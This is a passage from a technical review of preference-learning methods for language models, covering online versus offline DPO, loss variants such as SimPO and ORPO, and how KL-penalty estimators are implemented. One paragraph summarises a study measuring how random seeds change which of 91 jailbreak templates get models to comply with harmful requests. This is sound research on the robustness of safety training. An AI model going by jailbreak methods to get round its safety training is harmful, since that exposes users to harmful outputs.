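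The order probably matters because it keeps each pair close to what the policy writes at that point in training. After a full shuffle, a policy that has barely changed may train on two responses from a much later policy. If the earlier policy would almost never write either response, changing their relative probability has little effect on its output. Offline training also worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model than when both came from improved policies.

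The third test showed that policies can be good at classifying pairs and bad at writing responses. On the original preference pairs, offline policies reached an accuracy of 60% to 70%, while online policies stayed below 50% but wrote better responses. The online policies' low accuracy is less surprising given that they had not trained on those pairs and may rarely have written anything like them. Accuracy may still matter for online training, which depends on the judgments of a preference model that was more accurate than the policies on fresh responses.

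### Coverage and the KL penalty

Coverage theory offers one explanation for the problems with offline training. As discussed earlier, DPO needs much broader data coverage than RLHF. *The Importance of Online Data* traces this difference to the KL penalty, which only RLHF computes on responses the policy generates.

If all the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF optimum has a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most 2R/β. The optimum can improve on the reference policy's expected reward by at most 2R, and the KL penalty cannot exceed that gain. DPO has no such limit, even if its implicit reward is accurate on average for responses from the reference policy.

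The paper tested this explanation with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and calculates it on fresh, unscored samples. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on summaries, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Because the samples carried no reward information, this is good evidence that fresh samples can help through the penalty alone. But PPO had achieved a higher win rate in earlier work, so the penalty probably isn't the whole explanation.

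Swamy and colleagues also doubt that the penalty explains everything, partly because their online and offline runs both used DPO's built-in regularization. This argument is weaker than it looks because the responses in the online runs came from the reference policy itself, so the same formula restrained the policy on responses it was likely to write.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) extends coverage theory to several rounds of training. Each round moves the policy closer to the optimum, which makes the next samples more informative. In the paper's model, the number of labels needed for an error of ε grows as log(1/ε) for online DPO, but in the worst case as 1/ε² for a method that samples only from the initial policy. At ε = 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000. The theorem assumes that every round brings new labels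 based on people's true preferences, so it explains why collecting new labels helps, but not why scores from an old reward model are useful.

### Is judging simpler than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favor a different explanation, which they call a generation-verification gap: in many tasks, it is easier to recognize a good answer than to produce one. In a maze, for example, anyone can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A limited set of comparisons might be enough to teach a network how to check a route but not how to find one. Reinforcement learning can then find the route through computation, without more data.

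On this view, RLHF benefits from searching only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies directly. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would find the same solution if it were limited to the same policies as RLHF, but the only practical way they know to limit it is to train a reward model first.

Some of the evidence suggests that summaries are easy to judge. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy. Explicit reward models also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than implicit ones. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely improved the win rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from having more samples.

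DPO's rewards may instead be less accurate because they are sensitive to wording, as Razin and colleagues argue. Their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, described earlier, showed that an implicit reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even when the model cannot write a correct one. They also prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a probability that started at one in a trillion could rise to at most about one in 45 million. Reinforcement learning could still benefit from the more accurate reward model, whatever the cause.

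It is also hard to predict which tasks have a generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that earlier work found none on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In its own experiments with synthetic facts, a gap appeared only within a certain range of exposure to the data. The gap may therefore depend on the model's training as well as the task.

### When a reward needs fewer comparisons

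*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) gives a mathematical example in which a reward is easier to learn than a policy, because a simple reward can require a complicated policy. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but the optimal probability of a token depends on the reward of every possible continuation and on how likely the reference policy is to write each one.

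The example is a two-token task in which a token has d features, but only k of them affect the reward. With n comparisons, the squared error of the best reward estimate shrinks roughly as (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks as d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

This advantage depends on an estimator that explicitly searches for a reward with few features, which is impractical at scale. A faster estimator has a guaranteed error of √(k log d/n). The proof that DPO can do no better than d/n applies only when n is at least about d², and at that size the faster estimator's guarantee is worse than DPO's. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a practical method has the advantage. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, and explicit rewards did better than implicit ones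 as the data became scarcer. This supports the general idea, but the model is small and old.

With unlimited data, the better method depends on what each model can represent. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the policy is expressive enough, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If the two models have exactly the same limitations, the methods perform equally well. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both in this last case, but only by giving it new labels based on true preferences. In their experiments, RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead.

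### A lower loss can mean a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, separate methods that optimize win rate from those that do not. They argue that a sound measure of a policy must respect people's preferences and weight each response by how often the policy writes it. They prove that only win rate, or a version that rescales the preference probabilities, meets their conditions. RLHF maximizes such a version under Bradley–Terry, apart from the KL penalty. DPO does not, because its loss weights pairs by how often they appear in the dataset.

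Online DPO corrects the weighting, but its loss still measures how well the policy predicts preferences instead of how often its responses win. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and people prefer A 90% of the time. The reference policy generates each with probability 0.5, and β is 1. The table shows the DPO loss on pairs sampled from the current policy.

| Probability of A | Win rate against the reference | Online DPO loss |
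|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.587 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.627 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.693 |

A policy that always writes A has the highest win rate but the same loss as the reference. Its two samples are always identical, so the loss gives each a 50% chance of being preferred.

Online DPO treats each batch as fixed, and in the example its updates keep moving the probability of A toward 90%, the RLHF optimum, even as the measured loss starts to rise. Win rate is therefore a better basis than loss for choosing checkpoints, as Zhang and Ranganath recommend.

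Their experiments also show that the right objective does not guarantee a high win rate. They trained Pythia-2.8B with PPO on OpenAssistant, a dataset of ranked chatbot replies. Across four values of β, RLHF's win rate against the starting model was between 58% and 67%, well below what its theory predicts. When they replaced the learned reward with the judge's exact preferences, the win rate was only 44% to 54%. Across all their versions of win-rate optimization, a lower training loss went with a higher win rate, while β and the source of the reward had no clear effect. They conclude that the difficulty of optimization matters more than the choice of objective.

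### Which predictions have researchers checked?

All these theories are consistent with online DPO beating offline DPO, so that result does little to distinguish them. They differ more in when they predict online DPO will help.

| Theory | Online DPO | Tasks where writing is no harder than judging |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Helps most when the fixed pairs differ from what the policy writes | Can still help if coverage is poor |
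| Generation-verification gap | Helps through the reward model, wherever the fixed pairs come from | Should not help |
| Fewer comparisons for rewards | Helps if the learned reward is more accurate than the implicit one | Little statistical advantage |
| Win-rate optimization | Corrects the weighting of responses, but the loss remains a poor guide | No specific prediction |

Swamy and colleagues tested how much the fixed pairs mattered by sampling them all from the starting model and having GPT-4o label them. With these pairs, online DPO from the starting model only roughly matched offline DPO. This result fits coverage theory better than their own theory, which predicts that online DPO would keep its advantage. A further online round did improve the offline DPO model, but both theories allow for that because the model had moved away from its training data.

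They also tested two tasks on which writing should be no harder than judging. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training raised the win rate of offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A judge needs to know the reference summary, and a writer who knows it can copy it. Online training gave no improvement here, although another pass of offline DPO gave a slight one.

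Both results match the prediction of Swamy and colleagues, but other theories can explain them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. And a reward model has little chance of learning ROUGE-L for a post whose reference summary it has never seen, so its scores on fresh samples may be useless. A more decisive test would vary how hard it is to write a good response while holding response length and reward model accuracy fixed.

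Two more predictions of the generation-verification account remain open. The first is that the benefit of online training should disappear with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues found that the benefit stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data, which they attribute to having too little data even at the maximum. The second is that the benefit should grow on tasks that require long-range planning, which they did not test. PPO's large lead on programming problems, described in the previous section, cannot settle whether the second prediction holds, because PPO's reward came from running the programs and so added information that no fixed set of preference pairs contained.

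## How much do the loss function and the implementation details each matter?

For methods that learn from a fixed set of preference pairs, the choice of loss function usually matters less than how well the developer tunes the training. Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for the DPO loss, but most of the reported advantages shrink or disappear when every loss gets similar tuning. Bad settings can reduce performance by far more than a better loss improves it.

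### Two losses that divide by length

The DPO loss uses the log-probability of a whole response, which is a sum over its tokens, so long responses tend to have more influence on it. Length-normalized DPO, which the open training recipe *Tulu 3* (2024) uses, takes the average per token instead. If |y| is the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

L_LN = − average of log σ( (β/|y_w|) log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − (β/|y_l|) log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

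Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also remove the reference policy and require a margin γ:

L_SimPO = − average of log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

The β log Z(x) term cancels in DPO's derivation, but dividing by length makes it differ between responses of different lengths, so it no longer cancels. Length-normalized DPO omits the term anyway, so its solution is no longer the RLHF optimum. Suppose two responses have the same reward, and the solution makes each token of both 2% more likely on average. If one response has 100 tokens and the other has 500, the shorter becomes about 7 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the longer about 20,000 times as likely. RLHF would multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

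SimPO also gives up the KL penalty, so nothing in its loss ties the policy to the fine-tuned model it started from. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out that one can treat SimPO as having a uniform reference policy, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. That policy's average log-probability per token is the same for every response, so it cancels when the loss compares two responses. Meng and colleagues found that the trained policy stayed fairly close to the starting model anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. They concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

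SimPO's margin, γ, departs from the Bradley–Terry model, in which two responses' chances of beating each other must add up to 100%. If the responses have equal rewards and γ is 1.4, SimPO's formula gives each about a 20% chance, for a total of about 40%.

In return, SimPO's implicit reward ranks responses by their average log-probability, so its reward accuracy equals its length-normalized ranking accuracy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that DPO's implicit reward often does not rank responses this way.

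### What length normalization does to beta

Length-normalized losses use much larger values of β than DPO's usual 0.01 to 0.1, but dividing by length puts the effective values in the same range. With β = 5 and a 500-token response, each nat of the response's total log ratio is multiplied by 5/500, or 0.01. For a 50-token response, the multiplier is 0.1. The two responses in a pair can also have different effective values. If the preferred response has 250 tokens and the dispreferred one has 500, a nat gained by the preferred response counts as much as two nats lost by the other.

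Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 for SimPO. Because SimPO divides the log-probability of a response by its length, this is equivalent to a β of 0.004 to 0.005 without normalization for a 500-token response. They tested SimPO on four combinations of model and data. On Mistral-7B fine-tuned on open chat data, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Removing the margin lowered SimPO's win rate to 16.8%. Removing length normalization lowered it to 11.9%, below DPO, and the model produced long, repetitive text.

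However, Meng and colleagues tried 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only three values of β for DPO. They did search the learning rate separately for every method, which they say earlier work had often neglected.

### Twenty variants under one set of conditions

Li's March 2026 study, discussed earlier, is the broadest test of DPO's variants. Its software implements 51 algorithms, and the study compares eight of them across model sizes. In a separate experiment, Li used plain DPO and 19 variants to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K problems, with five random seeds for each algorithm.

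None of the variants scored significantly above plain DPO's 49.8%. The best, ORPO, averaged 53.9% with a p-value of 0.013, but Li required a p-value below 0.0026 because, with 19 comparisons, some variant will probably look good by luck. SimPO scored significantly below DPO, at 38.2%.

The variants may still differ by a useful amount, because the study can rule out only very large gains. Taken alone, ORPO's 4.1-point lead has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, but given the spread between runs, the lead would have had to exceed 6 points to count as significant. Li says five seeds are enough to detect a one-point difference in most cases. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so the difference between two five-run averages with that spread has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

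ORPO's lead may also come from imitation. It combines a preference term with ordinary training on the preferred response, and imitation alone, using the dataset's own solutions, scored 54.4% in Li's main comparison. DPOP, which penalizes any fall in the preferred response's likelihood, came second among the variants at 53.6%. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern on Mistral-7B, where ORPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 28.1% to 42.2% while DPO and SimPO both lowered it to about 22%. But ORPO did not help math in their runs on the instruction-tuned Mistral.

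### Why SimPO went from last to first

In Li's main comparison, SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. The strict score below requires the answer in a set format, while the lenient score accepts a number extracted from the response.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
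| KTO (learns from single labeled responses) | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With lenient scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7 billion parameters. Li acknowledges that formatting drives the reversal, so the reversal is weak evidence that SimPO makes large models better at math. Formatting matters even more at 3 billion parameters, where the model, before training, scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with lenient scoring.

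SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters may be due more to its settings than to its loss. Li says that each variant ran with its published defaults, but lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. To meet that margin, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the other response's by γ/β, or 5 nats, which makes its tokens typically 148 times as likely. The settings that Meng and colleagues used require a difference of only 0.12 to 0.8 nats. Hardly any pair can reach 5 nats, so every pair keeps almost its full gradient weight, and the model may have degenerated as it can under DPO when that weighting is removed.

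The best and worst of five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on MATH. All the models had trained on GSM8K problems, so the small gap on MATH suggests that this training transferred very little. It doesn't show how much the loss would matter to a developer who trains on competition problems. The study also has a single author, uses one model family and relies mainly on one benchmark. Its estimates of about one point for the loss function and about 50 for model size are too precise for this evidence.

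### When every loss gets its own tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses with the same hyperparameter search, over at least six values of β and four learning rates. They trained Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%.

A difference did appear on general chat with the larger models. Pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while pointwise losses raise the preferred response's score and lower the other's separately. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.0% to 21.5% with the pairwise losses and 13.5% to 17.3% with the pointwise ones. If the grouping made no difference, the four pairwise losses would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places. Differences within the pairwise group were about the size of the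 measurement error.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity. Some prompts have higher average scores than others, and a pointwise loss pushes the model to remove these differences even when it already ranks the responses correctly. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it can't use the capacity with either kind of loss, so pointwise losses should do worse than pairwise ones only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. This fits their results, but the explanation is hard to refute because it allows for no gap on either easy or very hard tasks. Li's runs don't show the pattern, since the pointwise loss Cal-DPO averaged 52.2%, above DPO, but they used a small model without tuning.

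Spangher and colleagues' comparison of 17 algorithms, discussed earlier, also found no single best one in more than 3,500 runs. Its version of DPO trained on freshly generated responses, so the study is weaker evidence about losses on fixed data than its size suggests.

### Learning rate, beta and the reference policy

Some of the largest effects in these studies come from settings. ASFT, a pointwise loss, originally had no β. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries rose by 43.4 points. The same change raised ORPO's win rate by 7 points. ORPO also improved when imitation and preference training were separated. With the original ORPO, which does both at once, Llama-3.1-8B had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. With a round of imitation first, followed by ORPO's preference term alone, the win rate was 24.1%, about the same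 as DPO's 23.4%. The difference between ORPO's original recipe and DPO therefore came mostly from the training procedure rather than the loss.

Low learning rates tend to work best. Spangher and colleagues list the best settings for 15 algorithms on three tasks. In 30 of these 45 cases, the best learning rate was 10^−7, the lowest in their search, and it was never 10^−5, the highest. Meng and colleagues found that the learning rate greatly affected the scores and that the best rate varied between losses. Li used 10^−6 for every method, which keeps the conditions identical but favors the losses that rate suits.

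The best β depends on the model. Meng and colleagues found that a small β worked better for Mistral-7B after basic fine-tuning, while a value as large as 10 could work better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They suspect that staying close to the reference policy helps less when the reference is weak. This is plausible, but an experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. When the initial fine-tuning used only 1% to 5% of the data, which should give a weak reference, DPO and IPO did better than losses without a reference. However, the researchers had chosen each method's settings using the full data, so another β might have changed the order. With 5% to 10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it.

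### How a response ends and how its tokens count

Reinforcement learning has many more implementation details to get wrong. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts and documented more than 20 of them.

Several implementation details concern the end-of-text token, which a model writes when it has finished. Many programs also use it as the padding token, which fills out short responses so that all responses in a batch have the same length. The program ignores padding during fine-tuning, so it also ignores the end of each response, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model is trained only on its score at the end-of-text token, so its score for a response cut off before that token isn't meaningful. In one example, the score was 0.65 at the end-of-text token but −1.83 two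 tokens earlier. Huang and colleagues gave cut-off responses a fixed reward of −1, which also encourages the policy to finish within the length limit.

PPO also conflicts with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. PPO's ratio of new to old token probabilities should be 1 before the model is updated. With dropout, two passes through the same model give different probabilities, so this ratio and the KL penalty become unreliable. The optional step of rescaling each batch's rewards by their standard deviation made the summaries shorter. Other details hardly mattered. For example, moving the padding from one side of the text to the other changed the largest model's average reward by about 0.0005.

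Averaging over tokens instead of summing can change the method. DPO's derivation uses the sum of a response's token log-probabilities, so a program that uses the average is running length-normalized DPO. If β is still 0.1, a 500-token response then has an effective β of 0.0002.

Implementers of GRPO face a similar choice between averaging the loss within each response first and pooling all the tokens. If a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 900, the first method gives each token in the short response nine times the weight of a token in the long one, while the second weights all tokens equally. Li found that a version of GRPO with a token-level loss beat one with a response-level loss by 12.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters and by about 18 points at 1.5 billion. The second gap may be too large, because the response-level score at that size came from a checkpoint after the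 first of three epochs.

### Rounding errors and random seeds

Two runs with the same code, data and seed can still produce different models. GPUs often add up gradients in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the losses of two such runs matched for the first two steps and diverged at the third. They also tried several ways of dividing the training state among eight GPUs, without changing the data or batch size. With one of these, the fine-tuning loss was higher than in two ordinary runs at 44 of 48 steps, by 0.37 on average.

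A new seed can affect behavior that users would notice. Chang and colleagues gave 75 pre-trained models of a billion parameters the same safety training (supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO) twice each, using different seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. The seed accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often models complied with harmful requests disguised by jailbreak prompts. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both seeds in only 67% of cases, although some of the differences reflect measurement noise. Still, the prompts that succeeded against a model were very similar across the two seeds, with a correlation of 0.984.

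Seeds can matter even more in PPO. Huang and colleagues trained each of their models with four seeds. At 1 billion parameters, two of the four models moved very far from the starting model, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85, and wrote strings of words without spaces. These two achieved a higher value of the RLHF objective, but GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. A researcher who tried only one seed could have concluded either that PPO worked at this size or that it failed.

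Running several seeds measures noise only if the seeds change the training run. Li discovered that the training code for imitation and preference losses never passed its seed to the data shuffler in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The shuffler used its default seed of 0 every time, so runs with different seeds were identical. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% with all three seeds. After Li fixed the error, the three scores were 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, and SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The ranking of the methods did not change, but the error had made the noise appear to be zero, so even a tiny difference between two losses would have looked real.

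The correction does not cover every result. In the test of 20 variants, 12 still had identical final losses across all five seeds, so it is unclear what the reported variation in their accuracy represents. Li repeated runs with working seeds only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the scores at 7 billion, where SimPO came first, effectively come from a single run per method.

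## Does the KL penalty in the code match the KL penalty in the formula?

The KL penalty in the code often does not match the one in the formula. Many GRPO implementations calculate the size of the penalty correctly but use the wrong gradient for it, so they train toward a different policy from the one in the formula. The error is small while the policy stays close to the reference policy and grows as it moves away. Related mistakes can cancel the penalty or reverse its direction.

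### Estimating the penalty from samples

The formula's penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log(π/π_ref) over every response the policy might write. There are far too many responses to compute it exactly, so programs estimate it from those that the policy has generated, usually token by token, and add up the estimates. They generally use one of three formulas from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper. If δ is the reference policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained policy's probability, the formulas are

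k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

k1 is the quantity in the definition, so its average is exactly the KL divergence. k3 adds δ − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so its average is exact too. The average of k2 is only approximately right, and only when the two policies are similar.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the policy gives the first a probability of 0.55 while the reference policy gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.005. A single sample of k1 is either 0.095 or −0.105, so a usable estimate takes many samples. A single sample of k3 is either 0.0044 or 0.0058.

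This makes k3 look like the obvious choice, and DeepSeek adopted it for GRPO. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this choice confuses estimating the size of the penalty with providing its gradient. Training uses only the gradient, which can be wrong even when the formula estimates the size well.

### In the reward or in the loss

A program can subtract β times the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, which is how PPO usually works. Or it can add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. To see why the placement matters, let f be any estimate that depends on the policy. The gradient of its average has two parts:

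gradient of (average of f) = average of (f · ∇log π) + average of ∇f

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The f · ∇log π term arises because changing the policy changes how often it generates each token. The ∇f term arises because the estimate for a given token also changes. Putting the estimate in the reward gives only f · ∇log π, and putting it in the loss gives only ∇f.

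Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating a KL estimate in the loss usually gives the wrong gradient. They found this mistake in pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source libraries such as TRL and Open Instruct. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) states the general rule behind it, which is that averaging gradients over the policy's own samples does not give the gradient of the average.

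For k1, ∇f is just ∇log π, which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one. The other part is therefore the whole gradient:

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

So k1 in the reward is correct, while k1 in the loss adds noise and no penalty.

Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π for each sample. k1 in the reward contributes the same term, so k2 in the loss is also correct, even though its average is not the KL divergence. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence for samples from the current policy.

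Differentiating k3 gives (1 − δ) · ∇log π, which averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). The penalty in the formula is KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the two policies in the opposite order. Researchers usually call KL(π_ref ‖ π) the forward KL and KL(π ‖ π_ref) the reverse KL, although Tang and Munos use "reverse" for KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Both divergences are zero only when the policies are identical, so k3 in the loss does pull the policy toward the reference. But Tang and Munos show that this pull is accidental. It comes entirely from the δ − 1 term in k3, which was only supposed to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any number λ keeps the average exact but makes the gradient λ times as large. At λ = 0, the formula reduces to k1 and the pull disappears.

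### A policy far from the reference

Suppose the policy now gives the first token a probability of 0.99, while the reference policy still gives it 0.5. The table shows the gradient with respect to the first token's logit. When the gradient is positive, training lowers the logit and brings the policy back toward the reference.

| Version | If the first token comes up (99%) | If the second comes up (1%) | Average |
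|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 0.007 | 3.87 | 0.045 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.010 | −0.99 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.005 | 48.5 | 0.49 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.002 | −44.6 | −0.44 |

With k3 in the loss, the average gradient is 11 times too large, and nearly all of it comes from the rare second token. On the other 99% of samples, the pull toward the reference is weaker than it should be. Liu and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which the pull levels off for tokens that the policy overuses and explodes for tokens that are rare under the policy but likely under the reference policy. A run could go for many samples with too little regularization and then receive one very large update.

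k2 estimates the KL divergence in this example at 0.31 on average, less than half the true value of 0.64, yet its gradient is right. k3 gets the value right and the gradient wrong.

With k3 in the reward, the average gradient is negative, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. In general, this version gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the forward KL. Near the reference, the two gradients almost cancel, leaving almost no penalty. In the two-token case, the forward KL gradient outweighs the correct one once the policy is far from the reference.

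### A different optimum

The formula for the optimal policy assumes the reverse KL. Tang and Munos give the corresponding formula for the forward KL, in which each response's probability is

β · π_ref(y|x) / (c − r(x, y))

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table applies both formulas to the three-response example from the first section.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Forward KL, β = 1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | Forward KL, β = 0.1 |
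|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.433 | 0.360 | 0.0001 | 0.049 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.126 | 0.000000003 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.471 | 0.514 | 0.9999 | 0.936 |

At β = 1 the two optima are fairly similar. At β = 0.1 the reverse KL nearly eliminates B, the worst response, while the forward KL still gives it a probability of 1.5%. The forward KL heavily penalizes a policy for giving almost no probability to a response that the reference policy generates. That may help preserve variety, but a developer who derived β from the usual formula would get a different policy from the one the formula describes.

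Tang and Munos confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible responses. When they combined a reward with the k3 estimator in the loss, the policy approached the forward-KL optimum instead of the reverse-KL optimum.

### Choices that affect later tokens

So far each response has been a single choice, but in a longer response, an early token affects the KL divergence at every later position. Suppose the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities to the first word, but their predictions diverge sharply after one of the possible first words. The full gradient lowers the policy's probability of that word. A loss that differentiates k2 separately at each position gives no gradient at the first position, because the two distributions are the same there.

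Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward is equivalent to k2 in the loss, but their proof treats the whole response as one action. When a program applies k2 token by token, it gets only part of the gradient. Putting k1 in the reward gives the full gradient if the program penalizes each token for the divergence at its own position and at all later ones.

k3 in the loss is harder to interpret. At each position it gives the gradient of the forward KL for the next token, but it averages over text that the trained policy wrote, whereas a forward KL between whole responses averages over text from the reference policy. Tang and Munos conclude that it isn't even a partial gradient of any established divergence between whole responses.

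The paper tests how much these errors matter in two settings. The first trains Llama 3.1 8B on MATH problems with a reward for matching the correct answer. The policy stayed near its starting point, and with k3 in the loss it achieved about the same reward at any given KL divergence as with the correct token-level gradient. It did worst with k1 in the loss, moving furthest from the reference for the same reward.

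In the second setting, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing the KL divergence between them, with no other reward. The two policies started far apart. Using k3 in the loss reduced the divergence only slightly, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. The full gradient for whole responses reduced it faster, especially with techniques to cut the noise.

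### Four configurations put to the test

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems, using only samples from the current policy, and tried four values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
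| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Correct gradient minus forward KL gradient | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

The collapse fits the theory well, since k3 in the reward can drive a policy away from the reference. The instability of k1 in the loss is less clear-cut. It affected Llama at every β except 0.1, but Qwen only at some values. Liu and colleagues, who trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at β = 0.5, found almost no difference between k1 in the loss and no penalty. Both results are compatible with a pure-noise gradient, because the damage from noise depends on the model and the settings.

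Both stable configurations improved the models, but k1 in the reward improved them more. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave 6.21% higher accuracy than k3 in the loss on two sets of math problems, and 19.06% higher accuracy on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. These are relative gains, so a 6.21% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 53%. For Llama, the gain was larger on math (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). The advantage seems real, but there is no consistent evidence that it is largest on unfamiliar subjects.

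Shah and colleagues also put the same estimate in both the reward and the loss. This supplies both parts of the gradient, so the gradient should be correct for any estimate whose average is exact. In the two-token example, the errors of k3 cancel because the two parts, −0.44 and 0.49, add up to the correct 0.045. When they trained Qwen at β = 0.1, k3 in both places beat k3 in the loss alone on every evaluation. It even did best on the science questions, although k3 in the reward alone had caused collapse. This is good evidence that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

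The reason the correct gradient leads to better models is less clear. The same β can produce penalties of different strengths, because the gradients differ in size as well as direction. Both stable configurations did better with a smaller β, so k1 in the reward may have done better partly because it restrained the policy less. In a separate experiment, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 predicted the inputs or outputs of code, using no penalty gave the best result.

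Shah and colleagues examined the trained models to explain the difference in accuracy. The forward KL was lower with k3 in the loss, as one would expect, and the policy's outputs were less varied with k1 in the reward. They acknowledge that neither measurement explains the difference. A comparison at equal KL divergence would help. Tang and Munos made one on MATH and found little difference.

Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 in the loss on their smaller model. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference and rewards varied less. This supports the claim that k3 often regularizes too weakly in practice, despite its occasional huge gradients, but a tighter penalty doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

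### Samples from an older policy

All these derivations assume that the samples come from the current policy. GRPO and PPO usually make several updates on one batch, so after the first update the samples come from an older policy, π_old, and the terms that should average to zero no longer do.

k1 in the loss then becomes actively harmful. Its gradient lowers the probability of whatever the older policy wrote, good or bad, so once the current policy has moved away from the older one, this term pushes it further. Shah and colleagues found that the instabilities of k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward were worse with older samples, while k1 in the reward remained stable.

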